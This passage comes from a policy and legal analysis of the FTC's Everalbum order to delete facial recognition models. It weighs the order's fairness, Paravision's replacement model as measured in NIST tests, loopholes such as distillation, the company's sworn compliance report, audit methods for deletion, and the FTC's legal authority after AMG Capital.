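Lee's other main argument concerns what she calls the algorithmic supply chain. One firm may collect photos, another may train a general model on them, and a third may adapt that model for a product that many businesses use. If the FTC orders the third firm to delete its version, the firm that collected the photos unlawfully may lose nothing. If the FTC orders the deletion of the general model instead, it may disrupt products made by companies that did nothing wrong. Wilf-Townsend describes a related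 problem with models that anyone can download. A court could order Meta to delete its Llama model, but other people would still have their copies.

This criticism applies less to Everalbum, which collected the photos, trained the models and sold the technology itself. Any loss to its business customers would have been a side effect of an order against the company responsible. For longer supply chains, Hutson and Winters' argument about tracking data also suggests a reply, which is that businesses that might lose a supplier's model have a reason to ask how the supplier got its data. But a small business may have no practical way to check the answer. Lee accepts that deletion can be justified when the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great, but wants regulators to have other remedies too.

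Some critics thought the Everalbum settlement did too little about facial recognition itself. In *US FTC Requires Deletion of AI Models Developed from Data Unfairly Obtained*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy said it would urge the FTC to take a stronger stand. Chopra supported moratoria on the technology, which he called "fundamentally flawed". A company that deletes one model can still use lawfully obtained photos to build another that is just as useful for surveillance. But the FTC had charged Everalbum with deceiving its users, and a ban on facial recognition would have gone well beyond correcting that deception.

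### Enforcement and legal authority

Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that courts may sometimes prefer deletion because it is easier to administer than the alternatives. Filters and further training reduce unwanted outputs without reliably eliminating them, so a judge would have to decide how many failures to tolerate. Deletion sets a clearer standard, but an enforcer still has to find every model the order covers and make sure the company has stopped using it.

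The FTC's legal authority is also unsettled. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, decided in April 2021, the Supreme Court held that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency ask courts for injunctions, doesn't let it recover money for past violations. Wilf-Townsend argues that model deletion survives this ruling because it involves no payment and prevents future use of the model. This defence is in tension with Slaughter's comparison of deletion to giving up past profits, because the closer the resemblance, the more vulnerable deletion looks under *AMG*. Hutson and Winters want lawmakers to write the remedy into statute to protect it from challenge.

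Kaminski suggests that Chopra and Slaughter may have been trying to replace the FTC's lost monetary powers. That could help explain why the agency used deletion more often after 2021, but the Cambridge Analytica order and the proposed Everalbum settlement both came before the Court's decision.

The disagreements are about whether deletion removes what a company gained, whether it fits the violation, whether anyone can verify compliance, and whether the FTC has the power to order it.

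## What the Everalbum record shows on the disputed points

### The replacement model

Everalbum said it had replaced its models trained on Ever photos before the order required it to delete them. The company announced on 31 July 2020 that it would close the Ever app, and shut it down on 30 September. In a statement on the closure, Paravision blamed the dominance of large technology companies in photo storage and an increasingly unprofitable consumer business. It promised to delete all photos and videos from Ever and not to train any more models on them, but made no promise about the models it already had. It also acknowledged using the photos to train models "for both our consumer and enterprise customers", which contradicts the denial that CNET had reported in 2019.

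Paravision has said that in September 2020 it released a new model that used no Ever data, about four months before the FTC announced the settlement and more than ten months before the deadline for deleting the old models. NIST's February 2021 results give some idea of how the switch affected accuracy. In a press release about them, the company said that its submission, which used no Ever data, made 25–30% fewer errors than its previous one and ranked first among vendors from the US, UK and EU.

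*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) gives results for both versions, paravision_005, which NIST validated on 11 December 2019, and paravision_007, which it validated on 1 February 2021. In the main test, the software searches a gallery of police mugshots for someone who is in it. At the lenient setting, a search counts as a miss if the right person isn't the top candidate. At the strict setting, the right person must also score above a threshold, which NIST sets so high that only one in 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery returns a false match.

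| Test | Misses by paravision_005 | Misses by paravision_007 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient, 1.6 million people in the gallery | 0.15% | 0.12% |
| Lenient, 12 million people | 0.19% | 0.15% |
| Lenient, new photo taken 14 to 18 years after the old one | 0.70% | 0.30% |
| Lenient, face seen from the side | 7.9% | 6.6% |
| Strict, 1.6 million people | 0.41% | 0.40% |
| Strict, 6 million people | 1.74% | 2.11% |
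| Strict, 12 million people | 10.37% | 10.97% |

At the lenient setting, the new version made 20–28% fewer errors on ordinary mugshots, depending on gallery size, which roughly supports the company's claim. The absolute difference is small, at about 50 fewer misses in some 155,000 searches of a gallery of 1.6 million people. At the strict setting, which matters more when nobody reviews the results, the new version was barely better in smaller galleries and slightly worse in the largest.

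It also missed every search of traveller kiosk photos at the strict setting, while the old version missed 13.2%. At the lenient setting, it did slightly better than the old version on the same photos, so it could still recognise the faces. It probably gave a few pairs of different people extremely high scores, which pushed the strict threshold too high for true matches to meet.

Overall, Paravision's software remained among the most accurate in the world, but the comparison doesn't measure how much the Ever photos contributed. NIST notes that developers don't disclose their training data, so it is only an inference that paravision_005 used Ever photos. The timing supports that inference, since NIST validated that version four months after Everalbum compiled its August 2019 dataset. So does the FTC's allegation that the company built its Paravision services with the resulting model.

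The two versions are also nearly fourteen months apart, and the company could have changed its methods as well as its data in that time. Grother and colleagues found that many developers had cut their errors by a factor of two to five since 2018. A fair comparison would use a model that Paravision trained in early 2021 by the same methods but with the Ever photos included, and no such model has been made public.

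### What the company kept

The order left Everalbum with several benefits from the deleted models: any revenue from selling them, its customers, the reputation it had gained from earlier NIST rankings, and its engineers' knowledge of which designs worked. Both versions in the NIST test produce 4,096-byte templates and come with similar amounts of configuration data, 543 and 529 megabytes. This is consistent with retraining a familiar design on different photos, but the evidence is weak because some other developers' templates are the same size.

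Investors do not seem to have regarded the deletion as crippling. Paravision raised $23 million in May 2021, the month the order became final.

*Position* (2026), a paper on infringement in AI training, cites Everalbum as a precedent for preventing companies from keeping the proceeds of unlawful data collection. The record only partly supports this. The order required the company to delete the models, but it had already replaced them, so they were probably worth little to it by then. Wilf-Townsend suggests that much of the model's value came from Ever photos. This may well be right for 2017 to 2019, when the photos gave the company a head start that deletion in 2021 could not undo.

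The threat of deletion may still have led Everalbum to pay for other training data and build a replacement early, if it expected the FTC to demand the models. It also had commercial reasons to do so, since the NBC report had damaged its reputation and the app was closing. No public evidence shows which mattered more. The outcome suggests that a business can survive losing a core model, at least if it has time to prepare and can obtain other data.

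### New models that learn from old ones

The order covers any model developed even partly with Ever users' biometric information, but a company can transfer what an old model has learned to a new one without reusing any photos. In distillation, the company trains the new model to produce the same embeddings as the old one. It could also use the old model to sort unlabelled photos by person, then train the new model on those labels. Or it could use the old model only to remove mislabelled or duplicate images from a collection it had bought.

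The order most plausibly covers distillation, because the new model is trained to match the outputs of a model trained on Ever photos. If the order didn't cover it, Everalbum could have kept most of the benefit by copying the old model's behaviour before deleting it. The case is weaker for a new model trained on data that the old model had cleaned, since the old model would have affected only which images were used. In both cases, Everalbum could have argued that it developed the new model with software, not with biometric information from users. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) raises the related concern that companies can use synthetic data to get round the need for consent.

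The company's public statements don't settle the matter. In its 2022 compliance report, Paravision stated that the technology it sells "was not trained on any Covered Information collected through the Ever application". "Covered Information" is the order's broad term for users' personal information. The statement would still be true if Paravision had trained a model on purchased images that an older model had sorted or labelled, though there is no evidence that it did this.

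### Whether the charges match the deleted models

Critics of model deletion argue that it can be out of proportion to the violation. The Everalbum complaint raises a different problem, because the company does not appear to have obtained its training photos through either of the two deceptions charged. The reading below is based on the dates and facts in the complaint and is not a finding by the FTC or a court.

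Count II concerned photos that Everalbum kept after users deactivated their accounts. According to the FTC, the scripts that selected training images excluded faces from deactivated accounts. Some users could have deactivated their accounts after their photos went into a dataset, but Everalbum would then have used the photos before it broke its promise to delete them.

Count I concerned the help article implying that face recognition was off unless users turned it on. Everalbum posted the article in July 2018, after compiling the first three datasets, the last of them in June. The article therefore can't have misled anyone into supplying photos for those datasets. The company compiled the fourth in August 2019, after letting all mobile app users choose whether to turn on face recognition, and used only photos from people who had turned it on. Some of them may have uploaded photos while the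 article was misleading, but they had since opted in.

On this reading, Everalbum would have had much the same training data even if it had never posted the article and had promptly deleted the photos from deactivated accounts. The Kurbo case differs because the charge there concerned collecting the data used to develop the models.

The main reply is that the pop-up never mentioned helping to build a commercial product, so users who opted in to albums had not agreed to that. In the help article, Everalbum told users that turning on the feature meant they had "the approval of everyone featured" in their photos. The company was relying on its customers to give approval for people it had never contacted, without telling them what it would do with the faces.

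The FTC noted in its complaint that Everalbum had used some users' photos without express consent for purposes beyond the "Friends" feature, but it did not charge this as a violation. *Real Risks of Fake Data* explains that under FTC law a deceptive practice can be an omission as well as a false statement, so the agency could have made this a third count. Such a count would have connected the August 2019 model directly to the remedy.

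It might also have covered the June 2018 model, which Everalbum trained partly on photos from users who couldn't turn off face recognition in the app. The FTC alleged that the company discarded the first two models after testing and submitted the third to NIST, but did not say whether the company later discarded the third. If the August 2019 model started from the third model's weights, it was also influenced by photos from people who had never been asked for consent.

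The order is therefore easier to defend as a response to everything Everalbum did with the photos than as a response to the two counts.

### The compliance report

Paravision's compliance report, dated 5 May 2022, is the main public evidence that the company carried out the deletions. Aley signed the report under penalty of perjury, and the FTC released a redacted version after the World Privacy Forum asked for publication. In a single sentence covering all three deletions, Paravision stated that it had "timely submitted written statements to the Commission confirming it deleted the data required".

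The sentence refers to "data", although one of the three clauses concerned models and algorithms. The report doesn't include the earlier sworn statements, the number of models the company deleted, or where it had stored them. It also doesn't show whether the company checked backups and customers' installations, or whether it kept anything under the exception for legal obligations, which it would have had to disclose in the earlier statements.

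The company was more forthcoming about its current training data, which it said came only from three sources:

- public datasets, whose licences it reviews;
- employees who gave written consent;
- suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area, whose contracts require them to obtain consent for the images they sell.

These sources would satisfy the order, but they don't guarantee that everyone in the training data agreed to be included. Whoever compiled a public dataset grants the licence to use it, and may never have asked the people in the photos. For purchased images, Paravision relies on its suppliers to keep their promises.

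The report also contains a small error. Paravision wrote that it closed Ever about nine months before the order, when the gap was just over seven. The error has no bearing on the deletions, but it shows that a sworn document can contain mistakes, and the report's more important statements are much harder for an outsider to check.

The public therefore has only the company's sworn statement that it deleted the models. Because perjury is a crime, that statement is more credible than an ordinary assurance. For *Let My Data Go* (2026), researchers sent deletion requests to data brokers on behalf of invented consumers, and many brokers replied that they had deleted the data, although it had never existed. Those brokers were not under oath, but their replies suggest that some companies confirm deletions without checking their records.

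### What an audit could establish

A technical audit could check whether the company still has the old model and, separately, whether the model it now sells reflects the Ever photos.

No test can prove that the company no longer has the old model, because erasing one copy of an ordinary computer file doesn't show that no other copy exists. *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (2022), a theoretical paper, concludes that formal models of compliance with deletion requests must assume an honest data holder, unless the holder uses quantum memory. Inspectors could search servers, backups and training logs, and interview engineers, which would make cheating harder and riskier. The FTC reserved the power to demand records and conduct interviews, but the compliance report mentions no inspection or technical test.

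Researchers have made more progress on detecting the influence of particular data in a model. *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (2021) describes a simple audit for companies that alter a model to remove someone's data. The auditor trains a new model on the remaining data and measures how much it differs from the company's altered model. The company passes if the difference is below a set threshold. This works well for the paper's simple models, but retraining a large face recognition model would take a lot of computation, and two training runs on the same photos can give somewhat different results. The auditor would also have to trust the company's list of remaining data.

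An auditor could also test for "membership", meaning signs that particular records were in the training data. Training pulls photos of the same person into a tight cluster, so the auditor could check whether Paravision's current model clusters each Ever user's photos more tightly than those of similar people who were never in the collection. A clear difference would be a warning sign, though it could also arise if some of the same people appeared in a public dataset. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because distillation or data cleaning might leave too faint a trace.

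*Deletion You Can Check* (2026), a paper on removing data from language models, explains that one test isn't enough because general damage to a model can hide the signs that data was in the training set without removing the targeted data in particular. An auditor should therefore also check whether the model moved towards one retrained without the data, and whether it still works well on everything else. The paper also notes that the result depends on access, since a regulator may hold the versions from before and after the deletion, while an ordinary user has only the current one.

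*Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026), an audit of 263 released models, found that some reported unlearning figures changed after a harmless recalculation of values stored with the model. The removed data had not reappeared, but the change could still mislead someone relying on the figures to prove legal compliance.

A membership test on Everalbum's model would need some of the original Ever photos, and a before-and-after comparison would need the old model, but the order required the company to delete that model and some of the photos. The FTC could have asked an independent auditor to keep a sealed sample of both until the checks were complete, but this would have meant keeping people's photos for longer. NIST had also received both versions of the model as compiled software, so in principle a government agency could have compared their outputs for signs that one had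 copied the other. NIST's own test measured only accuracy and speed.

### Legal authority after *AMG Capital*

Everalbum gave up its right to judicial review when it settled, so no court considered whether the FTC could require the company to delete its models. If Everalbum had refused to settle, the FTC could have brought the case before an administrative judge and then the commissioners, and Everalbum could have appealed to a federal court.

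Section 5 of the FTC Act allows the agency to order a company to "cease and desist" from an unlawful practice, and courts give the FTC considerable freedom in choosing the remedy. In *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946), the Supreme Court held that courts should not interfere unless the remedy has no reasonable relation to the unlawful practices. *Ruberoid* allows orders that also forbid related conduct, which lawyers call "fencing in." In *Telebrands v. FTC* (2006), an appeals court assessed such an order by asking how serious and deliberate the violation was, how easily the company could repeat it with other products, and whether it had broken the law before.

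The order to delete photos from deactivated accounts would easily meet this standard, because it makes Everalbum do what it had promised. The order to delete models is more open to challenge. The company could have argued that it had not obtained the training photos through either of the deceptions charged. The FTC could have answered that both counts concerned users' control over their photos, and that the company had used those photos commercially without proper consent. That answer would have been stronger if the agency had charged that use as a violation.

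An order must also be clear enough to enforce. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court struck down an order to improve data security because it didn't adequately specify what the company had to do. An order to delete a particular model is much clearer than an order to make security reasonable. But a company accused of keeping a distilled model could argue that the words "in part" didn't give it fair warning.

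The Supreme Court decided *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* on 22 April 2021, two weeks before the Everalbum order became final. A lower court had ordered the defendants in the case, which concerned payday loans, to pay about $1.27 billion. The justices ruled unanimously that Section 13(b) does not authorise such payments. The ruling did not directly affect the Everalbum order, which the FTC issued through its own administrative process and which required no payment. The Court also left the agency's administrative powers in place, including a separate way to seek compensation for consumers under Section 19.

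*AMG* could matter more if the FTC asked a court to order deletion under Section 13(b). The Court read that section as aimed at stopping present and future conduct, not correcting past wrongs, so the FTC would do better to rely on Wilf-Townsend's defence of deletion than on Slaughter's comparison with past profits. In a challenge to either kind of order, a court would also decide for itself whether the FTC Act permits the destruction of a model, because *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of ambiguous laws.

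No court appears to have ruled on a contested FTC demand for model deletion. A federal judge approved the Kurbo order, but both sides had agreed to it. A court may first rule on model deletion in a private case, such as the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI. That ruling would not settle the FTC's authority, because the Copyright Act expressly allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies, and the FTC Act has no equivalent provision for models.
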